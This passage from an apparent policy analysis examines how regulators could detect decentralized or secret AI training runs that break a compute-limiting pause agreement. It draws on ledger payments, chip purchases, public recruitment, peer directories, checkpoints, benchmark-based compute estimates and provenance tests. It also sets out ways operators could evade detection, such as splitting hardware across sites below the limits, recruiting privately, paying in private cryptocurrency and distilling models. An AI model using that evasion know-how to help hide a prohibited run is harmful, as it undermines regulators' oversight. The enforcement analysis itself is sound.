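This makes the total computing much harder to estimate. Covenant's peers followed a common plan with a known amount of text, whereas Teutonic's miners chose their own data, hardware and training time, and the final model builds on a long series of their efforts. A regulator could learn from the ledger who was paid, but would have to ask each winner how much training they had done.

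### Other networks and rental markets

The records a training run leaves depend on the network it uses. Nous Research gave up its subnet on Bittensor and now has its own network, Psyche, which coordinates training through the Solana blockchain. When Lidin and colleagues wrote about Psyche in March 2026, its 40-billion-parameter Consilience run was still under way and accepted only approved contributors. Organisers who approve each contributor probably know more than that contributor's wallet address, so an investigator might learn more by questioning the organisers than by analysing the blockchain.

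Gensyn, another company in this field, is developing a blockchain market where people can pay for machine-learning work and check that it was done properly. Like Bittensor, its market would link payments to a particular kind of work.

Akash is a more general rental market, where computer owners bid to host customers' software. Its public leases identify the customer's wallet, the provider, the price and the chips requested. Bittensor, by contrast, makes the purpose of the work public but not the hardware. An investigator could see that one Akash wallet had rented several groups of powerful chips from different providers, but could not tell from this alone that they were used for training, because a company running a chatbot for customers in several countries might rent chips in the same way.

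### Payments that leave no public record

Some cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. If a run's organisers paid peers in one of these, address clustering would reveal little. Organisers can also avoid the blockchain by paying peers by bank transfer or giving them free access to the finished model.

Public payments on Bittensor may already be a poor guide to who is supplying the computing. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the network's 128 subnets destroyed at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners, partly because this supports the token's price. He asks how those miners earn anything. They may have private arrangements with the subnet owners, work for the owners, or do little work at all.

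Even when all the payments are public, they may go to only some of the people who trained models. On Bittensor's Subnet 9, miners had each trained a complete model, and the winner took the whole reward. The losers' registrations would still appear on the ledger, but their work would earn nothing. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) criticises this arrangement for encouraging miners to hoard their models, and proposes a joint run that rewards every contributor.

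A training run can use volunteers' hardware without paying for it. Epoch AI notes that Pluralis Research trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters through a volunteer network. The protein project Folding@home attracted far more computing than any paid training run has, and at its peak performed about 40 times as many operations a day as Covenant-72B averaged. Much of that came from home computers with too little memory for a large model, so the comparison overstates what volunteers could contribute to training. Volunteers have to hear about a project somehow, so public recruitment is a better trace of such a run than payments.

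For a closed run the ledger is no help at all, because the operator has no strangers to pay.

### Buying the hardware

The operator of a closed run still needs chips. Rahman argues that financial investigators are well placed to find the purchases, because a large hidden run needs so much equipment. He estimates that matching the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would take $441 million of hardware if every site stayed below the MIRI agreement's registration limit. He thinks spending on that scale by private organisations in market economies is easy to detect, and compares the search to how anti-money-laundering officials catch bank customers who split up large payments.

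The argument is convincing for the largest runs. A private company that spends $441 million has investors or lenders who expect to know where the money went, and accountants who have to record it. Rahman's figures make the argument less convincing for cheaper runs. The last column here divides his total cost by the number of sites.

| Computing to be reached | Sites | Total cost of hardware | Cost per site |
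|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (limit in the MIRI agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | $0.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | $0.9 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | $0.7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 million |

Each site costs less than a million dollars, regardless of how large the training run is. A bank or dealer that handles the order for one site sees a purchase of the same size whether the operator has two sites or thousands. The spending stands out only when someone adds up the orders, which requires knowing that the buyers have the same owner. Cloud companies face the same problem with customers who spread their rentals over several accounts.

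The hardware for the cheapest run costs $1.6 million, so there is little spending to add up. The run needs 32 H100 chips, which Rahman prices at $25,000 each, or $800,000 in all. The rest of the servers' parts raise the total to $1.3 million, and networking and other equipment raise it to $1.6 million. These chips normally come eight to a server, so the operator would buy four servers for about $330,000 each. Universities, hospitals and software companies make purchases like this without attracting any attention.

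The world's stock of AI chips gives a rough idea of how many innocent buyers there might be. Epoch AI estimates the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 490,000 purchases of 32 chips but only 1,600 purchases of the size that Rahman's $441 million run needs. The real numbers are much smaller, because a few companies own most of the stock. If 1% of it had gone to buyers of 32 chips each, there would be about 4,900 such buyers.

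Suppose one of those buyers was conducting an illegal training run, and a financial check could identify that buyer while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. Inspectors would have about 100 buyers to visit, which is manageable. About one flag in 100 would be correct, far better than the one in 50,000 for the same two-site run when a detector searched 100 million internet lines. Purchase records could therefore be useful even for the cheapest runs, if somebody collected them.

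Rahman's comparison with banking is weakest on this point. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a payment to avoid the report is a crime. Buyers of AI chips have no general duty of that kind, so investigators have no reports to search for a pattern. Rahman proposes that the authorities audit organisations they already suspect, but they have no reason to suspect a company that has bought four servers.

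The operator may not need to buy anything after a pause begins. A company that already owned 32 suitable chips would have only invoices from before the pause, when nobody had a reason to examine them. Purchases of used chips are also difficult to detect, because a sale between two small firms is harder to notice than an order from a manufacturer. For the $441 million run, Rahman chooses the A100, an older Nvidia chip that is cheap and plentiful. His argument also leaves out governments, which could pay for a secret run from a secret budget.

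## Public recruitment and networks that anyone can join

The organisers of an open run have to tell strangers that it exists, what hardware it needs and how to connect. A regulator can read the same instructions and join the run, which gives it records that outsiders don't have.

### What organisers publish

Pluralis Research advertises its runs very openly. Pluralis uses its home page to announce the current run and to invite people to help plan later ones, so a regulator could learn of a run before it starts. Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, an introduction to its training system, lists three past runs and links to joining instructions, a live dashboard and a leaderboard. The list gives the amount of training text, so anyone can estimate the computing by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

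| Run | Date | Tokens | Computing (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | 1.6×10^21 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion | 2.7×10^22 FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | 4.9×10^21 FLOP |

Only Pluralis-8B would have needed approval under the MIRI agreement, which sets the approval threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The largest of the three models used less than a fifth as much computing because Pluralis trained it only briefly, to test a new version of the system.

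A dashboard allows the same estimate while a run is still going. In mid-May 2026, Pluralis's dashboard showed 61 nodes training Pluralis-8B, nobody waiting to join and a speed of 122,000 tokens a second. At that speed, training a model of 8.6 billion parameters uses about 5.4×10^20 FLOP a day, so the run would have taken about 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP. The run later sped up. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports about 170,000 tokens a second over the 40-day run, which shortens the time to 13 days. A regulator who checked the dashboard once a week would have had enough warning.

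Covenant-72B was also easy to find. Its developers recruited from the existing community around the Bittensor blockchain and released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) both during the run and at the end. Outsiders could still misjudge the size of the run. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant's network at 9×10^17 FLOP a second, about 15 times the average implied by totals the developers later published. The higher figure may reflect the chips' rated speed rather than their speed during training.

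These projects usually also run chat servers, often on Discord, where newcomers ask for help. People who cannot get a node to connect often post their chip type and error message, and sometimes the name of their hosting company. An investigator could learn details from these posts that the organisers never meant to publish.

CrowdGPT, a much smaller project, asks the public to train a model together on their own computers. In December 2026 its servers failed under a rush of new users, but the rush had little to do with how much computing the project could use. *Crowd-v1*, the public page for CrowdGPT's first model, gives its size as 657 million parameters. By a common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 5×10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/190 of the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval. A regulator who ranked projects by popularity would therefore have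 ranked CrowdGPT far too high.

Elsewhere, the page gives the size as 502 million parameters, and the file size listed for the model fits the smaller number. The developers probably enlarged the model and updated only part of the page. Anyone can check the model's size by downloading the file and measuring it.

### What a participant can record

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, divides the model into seven stages. Each "worker", a machine with a graphics chip, holds one stage. Programs called trainers, which need no graphics chip, pass the text from stage to stage. Workers find each other through a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participating machines. Each worker renews its entry about every 30 seconds, and the entry expires soon after the worker stops renewing it.

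Workers and trainers have public internet addresses because other machines must be able to reach them. A member who keeps reading the directory can therefore list the peers and record when each one joins and leaves. Pluralis collects data in much the same way. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes a "health monitor" that gathered information about the nodes in the earlier Node0 run by reading their directory.

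The directory also holds the current training step and the number of text samples that each worker reports having processed. From these a member can estimate the computing used so far:

FLOP so far = 6 × P × B × n × t

Here P is the number of parameters, B the number of samples in a step (2,048 in this run), n the number of tokens in a sample and t the current step. The member can get B, n and t from the software and the directory, and can estimate P from the size of its own stage.

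A single member gets only part of the picture, because each stage has its own directory. Pluralis kept the first and last stages for its own machines, which left five for outsiders. If the system placed newcomers at random, an observer who joined repeatedly would need an average of

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 11.4

attempts to see all five. In practice a program called the Authorizer sends each newcomer to a stage that is short of machines, so the number could be higher or lower. The observer would also have to stay for a while, because people came and went throughout. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes, 669 arrivals and 607 departures, or one departure about every 95 minutes.

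A regulator who joined an illegal run would normally be helping to train the model. In Agora, however, most newcomers start with an outdated copy of their stage and spend their first 400 steps only receiving updates. A regulator could watch the run during those steps and leave before contributing anything.

#### Addresses without proof, and proof without addresses

Lidin and colleagues let every Covenant participant see where each peer's updates were stored, so a member could download the updates and check that each peer had done some training. But because the updates went through Cloudflare, the member would have learned the peers' slot numbers on the blockchain, not their internet addresses.

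In Pluralis-8B, by contrast, a member could find addresses but had little proof of what the machines at those addresses had done, because each worker reported its own sample count. Outside contributors sent their weights only to Pluralis's machines for averaging, so they could not inspect one another's work.

| What a member could obtain | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
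| Other peers' identifiers | All of them | Those in the same stage | Probably its neighbours' |
| Internet addresses | None | Those in the same stage | Probably its neighbours' |
| Other peers' separate updates | Yes | No | No, only partial sums |
| The whole model | Yes | No, one stage of seven | Yes |

Even in networks with direct connections, a member may not learn every peer's address. Many home computers sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so the software has to get past the router or send the data through a third machine, called a relay. In *Lattica*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system and made direct connections in roughly 70% of attempts. The rest went through relays, which would have hidden the peers' addresses from each other. An observer with a public address would probably connect directly more than 70% of the time, because a peer behind a router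 can usually open the connection itself.

A member's view of the network may also change from one run to the next. For Pluralis-13B, only four months after Pluralis-8B, Pluralis introduced a "Metadata Store" to coordinate peers, and workers began sending intermediate results directly to one another instead of through trainers. The direct connections should let a member see machines in other stages, but the store might let Pluralis control who reads the list of peers.

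#### Runs that approve their participants

An uninvited observer could have learned much less from Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, the public could contribute only by renting chips that Prime Intellect had selected, through the company's own platform. An investigator could have rented chips this way, but Prime Intellect could have limited what they saw on the machine.

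However, approval makes the organisers a better source, because they know whom they let in. A regulator with legal power over Prime Intellect could have asked it for a list of contributors. Much of that list was already public. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists 26 contributors of computing, including the companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI, though most appear only under usernames. An organiser who expected scrutiny would not publish such a list.

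Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-2, let many more people join but gave them the narrower task of generating attempts at problems. Under the division of roles described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), these participants would have received each new version of the model and could have followed its progress closely, but would not have needed to connect to the machines that updated it.

### How accurate file-sharing monitors were

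Copyright holders have used this method against file sharing for more than twenty years. In BitTorrent, the best-known file-sharing system, people who want the same file form a group and send each other pieces of it. A computer called a tracker gives each newcomer the addresses of others in the group. A monitoring company watches the group by joining it and asking for these addresses.

Collecting participants' internet addresses from an open network takes few resources. In 2010 Stevens Le Blond and colleagues at the French research institute Inria reported using a single machine to collect 148 million addresses on a file-sharing network in 103 days. For 70% of the files they studied, they also identified the address that first supplied the file. A training run has at most a few thousand participants, so the number of addresses would be no obstacle.

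Accuracy was a bigger problem. In 2007 and 2008 Michael Piatek, Tadayoshi Kohno and Arvind Krishnamurthy of the University of Washington connected measuring software to BitTorrent groups without downloading or uploading any files. Copyright enforcers still sent more than 400 complaints about the researchers' machines. When the researchers got trackers to list the addresses of three laser printers, the printers received complaints too. Many enforcers had evidently copied addresses from the tracker without checking whether anyone there was sharing the file.

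A monitor can avoid this mistake by connecting to each address and exchanging data with it. Tom Chothia and colleagues at the University of Birmingham found in 2012 that some monitors did connect directly, often within three hours of a user joining a group. Even then, the evidence identifies only an internet connection, which the customer may share with others in the household, neighbours and guests. In a 2012 case in New York, a film company's lawyer estimated that 30% of the customers named by internet providers were not the people who had shared the film.

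An inspector who relied on Agora's directory would have a similar problem to the monitors that accused the printers, because an entry is only a machine's own announcement. Checking that the machine answers requests would help. Tracing an address to a person might be easier than in the film case, since some participants rent machines from cloud companies, which know who their customers are. For home connections, the 30% figure is a reasonable rough guide to how often the subscriber might be the wrong person.

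Tracing nodes from inside a run is still far more accurate than searching ordinary internet traffic. When the hypothetical detector watched 100 million lines for a 34-node run, about one in 3,000 of its flags was correct. If an inspector traced 330 nodes from inside a run and 30% of the names were wrong, 231 would be right. The base rate is no longer a problem because the inspector starts from a group whose members have all announced that they are training a model.

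### The police action against NoName057(16)

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) is closer to a training run than file sharing was, because it directs volunteers' computers towards a common task, while file sharers mostly acted for themselves. The group floods websites with requests until they stop working. It has recruited openly on the messaging service Telegram, where volunteers could download its attack program, DDoSia. The program fetched a list of targets from the group's servers, and the group paid volunteers in cryptocurrency.

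In July 2025 police in about a dozen countries acted against the group in an operation that Europol and Eurojust coordinated. Europol estimated that the group had more than 4,000 supporters. The authorities disrupted over 100 servers, searched 24 homes and questioned 13 people. They issued seven arrest warrants, most for people thought to be in Russia, and made two arrests. They also used a messaging app to warn more than 1,000 supporters that they could be prosecuted.

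Open recruitment therefore helped the police reach about a quarter of the estimated supporters, but they arrested only about one in 2,000. The group claimed new attacks within days. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still naming it in a warning to local councils and other organisations. Its leaders remained out of reach, it could rent new servers, and a new volunteer needed only an ordinary computer.

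A training run might be harder to restore, depending on its design. Covenant's developers published checkpoints, so after a raid anyone with enough hardware could have resumed training from one. If police had seized Pluralis's machines during Pluralis-8B, the volunteers would have lost the first and last stages of the model, the trainers, and the machines that averaged their weights. CrowdGPT failed because it became too popular, which suggests that it too depended heavily on a few central servers.

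Participants in large runs also have more to lose than NoName's volunteers. Each Covenant peer needed a server worth several hundred thousand dollars. The server's owner would probably take a police warning more seriously than someone running DDoSia on a laptop would, and could not easily replace the server if the police seized it.

### Whether a ban would drive recruitment underground

Organisers recruit in public today because training a model over the internet is legal. If a pause made large runs illegal, they could move to private groups and admit only people they knew. A regulator who had relied on public websites and dashboards would then find only the small or careless projects. Even organisers who kept recruiting publicly would have good reason to stop publishing participants' names and live figures.

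NoName's attacks were illegal in the countries it targeted, but it went on recruiting openly because its leaders were safe in Russia. An organiser in a country outside the pause could do the same. A regulator could still watch the run and perhaps warn participants in its own country, but would have little power to stop it.

Where the ban was enforceable, secrecy would make it harder to gather enough computers, because a secret project could not use publicity to recruit. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that studies proteins, shows how much publicity can help. It had about 30,000 active devices before the Covid-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020 it announced that it would study the virus, news media around the world reported the announcement, and more than a million people eventually took part.

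A training run may need far fewer people than Folding@home did. Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43×10^18 FLOP a second. If about a million devices were active then, each contributed about 2.4×10^12 FLOP a second. A Covenant peer averaged about 3.6×10^15, or about 1,500 times as much.

The number of participants in a training run is a poor measure of how much computing it does. Node0-7.5B used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips, according to Snewin, and Covenant had about 24 active peers at a time. Covenant nevertheless did nearly 300 times as much computing, because its peers had far better hardware and the run lasted three months.

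Pluralis-8B did not depend much on outsiders either. When its dashboard showed 61 nodes, Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power. The outsiders' share probably grew later. The average speed that Avraham and colleagues report implies about 40,000 teraFLOP a second of rated capacity, compared with 28,000 on the dashboard in May. If all the growth came from outsiders, they supplied about 35% on average. Even then, Pluralis could have finished the run alone in about 62 days instead of 40.

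The number of strangers that a secret run would need therefore depends mainly on what they own. In a year, one Covenant peer would do about 1.1×10^23 FLOP at the rate it averaged. The middle column below divides each level of computing by that amount, leaving out the efficiency lost as a run adds nodes. The last column assumes that one admitted member in 100 is an undercover investigator. With N members, the chance of having let in at least one is

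1 − 0.99^N

| Computing to be reached in a year | Peers like Covenant's | Chance of admitting an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 9 | 9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 88 | 59% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 880 | Over 99% |

The one-in-100 figure is only an illustration, and careful organisers who admitted only old friends would do better. Members who are not investigators might also report the run. The pattern does not depend much on the exact figure, though. Nine server owners who trust one another could break the MIRI agreement's limit from a private chat group with almost no recruiting, while a group of 880 would have to recruit beyond its members' friends.

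Secrecy would most hinder runs on home computers, because they need so many participants. At Folding@home's peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about seven weeks, but it would need around a million devices. Splitting the model across them would get around their limited memory but would not reduce the number of people needed.

The objection is strongest for small groups with expensive hardware, who could easily turn an open run into a closed one and would then no longer have to guard against cheats. A ban would probably end mass participation wherever the police could enforce it. But it would mostly remove the weakest computers, and as server owners went private, the directories and dashboards that had made them easy to watch would disappear.

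## What released checkpoints show

The organisers of an open run usually publish the finished model, and many also publish intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can download these files, including a regulator who missed all earlier signs of the run. The files show how many parameters the model has and how they are arranged. With a little more information, a regulator can estimate how much computing the run used and test whether the developers started from somebody else's model.

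### Estimating the computing

For most language models, the usual rule of thumb comes close:

computing in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. If the model reads a text several times, its tokens count each time.

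For INTELLECT-1 the rule gives

6 × (10^10 parameters) × (10^12 tokens) = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

and for Covenant-72B, which trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens,

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is roughly half the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a model of the same size would reach after training on about 2.3 trillion tokens.

Estimates of a mixture-of-experts model's training compute count only the parameters active for each token. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that a DeepSeek model from May 2024, with 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens, took 1.02×10^24 FLOP to train, just over the limit.

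The file does not include the number of tokens, so a regulator has to take it from the developers but can check it against other published settings. Lidin and colleagues report that each Covenant peer read 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at every step and that an average of 16.9 peers contributed. Over the run's 185,700 steps, this gives about 1.2 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the stated total. The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models and accepts an error of up to 30%.

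### When the developers do not disclose the tokens

A model's size is a poor guide to how much compute its training used. One of the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 FLOP. An estimate based on the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter would have been 3,000 times too low.

A better method is to infer a range for training compute from test scores. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models whose training compute is known, fits a curve for each test, and uses it to estimate how much compute usually corresponds to the new model's score. Using several tests improves the estimate, as does leaving out models that trained much less efficiently than the new one. Developers rarely report the same tests, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that puts scores from different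 tests on one scale.

The runs that Lidin and colleagues compared show how well this might work. The computing figures come from the formula. MMLU tests general knowledge, and guessing scores 25% on it.

| Model | Training | Computing (calculated) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6×10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4×10^22 FLOP | 41.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
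| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | One cluster | 5.5×10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

A regulator who knew only Covenant's score would have compared it with those of K2 and Llama 2 70B and guessed that training took between 5 and 8×10^23 FLOP, which is close to the actual figure. The same method would have given a much too low estimate for Consilience. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests, although it had used nearly five times as much computing.

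The choice of test matters too. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain looked at GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Below that, most models did little better than guessing, so this test becomes informative only where the MIRI agreement's ban begins.

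Epoch AI gives each figure in its database a 90% range, which extends a factor of 3 either way for figures it rates "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". An estimate from test scores alone probably belongs in one of the wider ranges. With a factor of 10, a regulator could be fairly sure that a run had broken the 10^24 limit only if the estimate was above 10^25. A regulator could therefore use test scores to detect a gross violation, but would need the token count to judge a run near the limit.

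#### What pushes the estimate up or down

Training methods improve, so newer models score higher than older ones that were trained with the same amount of computing. Denain found this on both of the tests he examined. If a new model scores 12 points above the old trend on GPQA Diamond, a regulator using that trend will overestimate the computing used to train it tenfold.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the same effect. The student gains abilities that the teacher's developers paid for. The European Commission does not count the teacher's computing towards the student's total, so a distilled model can perform well and still stay below a legal threshold.

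Distributed training, by contrast, makes estimates of compute based on test scores too low. Scores reflect how much useful training a model received, and a distributed run wastes some of its operations. Rahman's simulated run of 10^26 FLOP produced a model equivalent to only 2.1×10^25 FLOP of useful training, and a regulator judging by scores would estimate roughly the lower figure.

So far, distributed training seems to reduce a model's performance only modestly. Epoch AI used the results reported by INTELLECT-1's developers to calculate that the model would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model released around the same time with a similar amount of computing, scores about the same. This is only one pair of models, and one of them specialises in programming, but the result is consistent with research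 that Kryś and colleagues cite, in which DiLoCo-style training sometimes did better than ordinary training. A regulator therefore can't identify a distributed run by looking for a model that performs worse than expected for the computing it used.

### Whether the developers started from an older model

The MIRI agreement would still allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. The owner of a suspiciously strong new model could therefore claim to have improved an old one. Researchers have developed several tests, mostly to settle disputes about copying, that could check this claim.

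*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order makes no difference to what the model does. Similar units in two models that started separately should therefore be in unrelated positions, whereas a model that someone has trained further keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the two orders match. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

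Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models that shared the same design. The test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens since splitting from its parent. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. At four stages of training, their tests gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.93, as expected for unrelated models.

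Anyone can defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version resists shuffling because it compares two sets of parameters that have to be shuffled together. It still identified a model after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, though it performed well on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

A much quicker tool, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), reads only samples of the file. It compares 100 to 300 MB of a model with a library of 37 well-known models, which takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the paper's trial, it identified the right parent for all 13 models tested and matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. The trial was small enough that a tool that wrongly matches 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on those 107.

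If the model is available only through an online service, a regulator can compare its answers with another model's instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test reports a match if the two agree more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90% of the true matches. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and none of the models' owners was trying to fool the test.

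These tools suit copyright disputes better than a pause. Bin Adil and Aamir designed theirs to report a match only when it is nearly certain, because a false match in a copyright dispute accuses an innocent developer. Under a pause, the harmful error is a missed match, which makes lawful further training look like an illegal run from scratch. Their tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. A regulator should therefore treat "no match" only as a reason to ask questions.

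No test of a model's parameters can detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random parameters. Zhu and colleagues count the student as independent, and it did need its own training run. But a regulator who estimated the size of that run from the student's benchmark scores would overestimate it and not know why.

Investigators may also need to find out who made an anonymously released model. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares models by how the overall strength of their parameters changes from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished models of different sizes by the same developer from unrelated models. Three older methods did this poorly or could not be applied. The method could suggest a developer to investigate if that developer has published other models.

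### Whether a checkpoint shows where training took place

Nobody has published a test that can determine from a checkpoint whether its developers trained it at one site or many. The closest evidence concerns other aspects of training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that two common optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters, leave measurably different patterns in those parameters. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could distinguish models by their outputs even when they had trained on the same data and differed only in their random initialisation or the order of the text.

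Averaging separate copies of a model every 30 or 100 steps might also leave a pattern. Researchers would need pairs of models that differed only in this respect to find it. Even then, the pattern would show that this method was used but not where the copies were trained, because a company can use DiLoCo inside a single building to cope with hardware failures.

Covenant's compression should leave more than two-thirds of the parameters identical between checkpoints saved one round apart. Each peer changed only 64 of every 4,096 parameters per round, so the 20 peers together could change at most 1,280, or 31%. Ordinary training changes nearly all of them, although rounding in the saved file can hide small changes. But Covenant's peers would have changed most of the parameters within about ten rounds, or three and a half hours, and developers normally publish checkpoints much further apart.

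### Checkpoints during a run and after it

A checkpoint from the middle of a run can give a regulator time to act. Developers usually label it with the step number, which can be used in the formula to calculate the computing done so far. Covenant averaged about 5.3×10^21 FLOP a day. After two days it passed the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval, and at that pace it would have needed about 190 days to reach the level the agreement would ban. A regulator who examined a checkpoint once a month would have had months to intervene, though a live dashboard would have given the same warning sooner.

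INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B released intermediate checkpoints. Lidin and colleagues tested one from Consilience while that project was still training, so outsiders can measure a model's abilities before it is finished. But each published checkpoint gives other people a starting point if the authorities stop the run.

The final release comes too late to stop the training or the model's spread. Covenant-72B takes about an hour to download on an average US connection, and its licence lets people copy and modify it freely. The release can still help investigators find the organisers, and the prospect of punishment might deter the next group.

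### What hosting platforms could do

Most developers publish their models on Hugging Face, which had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir note that uploaders can state which model theirs derives from, but that Hugging Face doesn't require or check this. An earlier survey they cite found that more than 60% of models listed no parent model.

A platform could require uploaders to state a model's parent, number of training tokens and total training compute, then check some of the answers itself. Scanning 2.9 million repositories at two minutes each would take one computer 11 years, or 1,000 computers four days. The platform could also start with the larger models. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most in the European Commission's examples, needs at least 4.6 billion parameters to reach 10^24 FLOP. This shortcut doesn't work at the approval level of 10^22 FLOP,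 because a model with 46 million parameters could reach it with the same number of tokens.

The most useful step would be for platforms to hold back large new models that match no known parent until someone has reviewed them, since platforms can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. This would delay many lawful releases, and a determined developer could avoid the review by using a personal website or file sharing. In a run like Covenant's, any peer could publish the model this way, since each already has a full copy.

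European law puts the main duty on developers. According to the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to a repository is the model's provider, and the repository's owner is not. When a group trains a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator. A regulator would therefore normally have a person or company to approach, unless the upload was anonymous.

The operator of a closed run doesn't have to publish anything. If the operator sells access to the model, a regulator can test its answers, but if the operator uses it only internally, outsiders can't examine it unless someone leaks the file. For example, after Miqu-70B leaked from the French company Mistral, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that it was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

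## How the traces work together, and how they compare with other ways of finding a run

The finished model usually appears too late for anyone to stop the run. Other traces appear earlier, but different people hold different traces. The table compares an open run that pays its participants (such as Covenant-72B), an open run on volunteers' machines (such as Pluralis's Node0), and a secret run on sites that one operator controls.

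| Trace | Who holds it | Open paid run | Unpaid volunteer run | Closed secret run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for participants | Anyone who reads it | Before the start | Before the start | None |
| Hardware purchases | Sellers and banks | Before the start, spread over many buyers | Often long before, for other purposes | Before the start, unless the operator already owned the chips |
| Knowledge of insiders | Staff, contractors, participants | Before the start | Before the start | From the planning stage |
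| Dashboard or list of nodes | The public or members | From the first day | From the first day | None |
| Network traffic | Internet providers, storage companies | From the first day | From the first day | From the first day |
| Job records | Cloud companies | During the run, for rented machines | During the run, for rented machines | During the run, for rented machines |
| Payments to participants | Anyone, if on-chain; exchanges may know the names | From the first reward | None | None |
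| Checkpoints | Anyone who downloads them | During the run or at the end | During the run or at the end | Only after a sale or a leak |

A regulator can learn of either kind of open run before training begins, without any legal powers. Sellers, banks and the operator's own staff hold the early evidence of a closed run, but they may not know what it means. All three kinds of run produce traffic from the first day of training, so a regulator may be tempted to start by looking for that.

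### Why the order matters

The detector imagined earlier catches 99% of nodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of other lines, so it is 990 times as likely to flag a node as an innocent line. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a line belongs to a node by the same number:

odds after a flag = odds before × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) = odds before × 990

The result depends on how investigators chose the lines to test.

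| Lines tested | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million lines, with 34 nodes among them | 1 to 2.9 million | 1 to 3,000 | 0.03% |
| A list with one node per 1,000 lines | 1 to 999 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A list with one node per 100 lines | 1 to 99 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A list with one node per 10 lines | 1 to 9 | 110 to 1 | 99% |

This matters because inspections are scarce. As a precedent for inspecting suspected sites, Rahman cites the arrangement that let the United States and Russia visit each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. Eighteen visits to lines flagged in a nationwide search would have a 0.6% chance of finding a node, whereas nearly every visit to a line on the shortest list would find one.

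The order of the tests doesn't affect which suspects remain, but it does affect how many people are searched. If an authority screened every line first and then crossed out everyone who wasn't on the list, it would search the records of 100 million customers instead of perhaps a hundred. Starting with a short list also lets investigators examine each line more closely and for longer.

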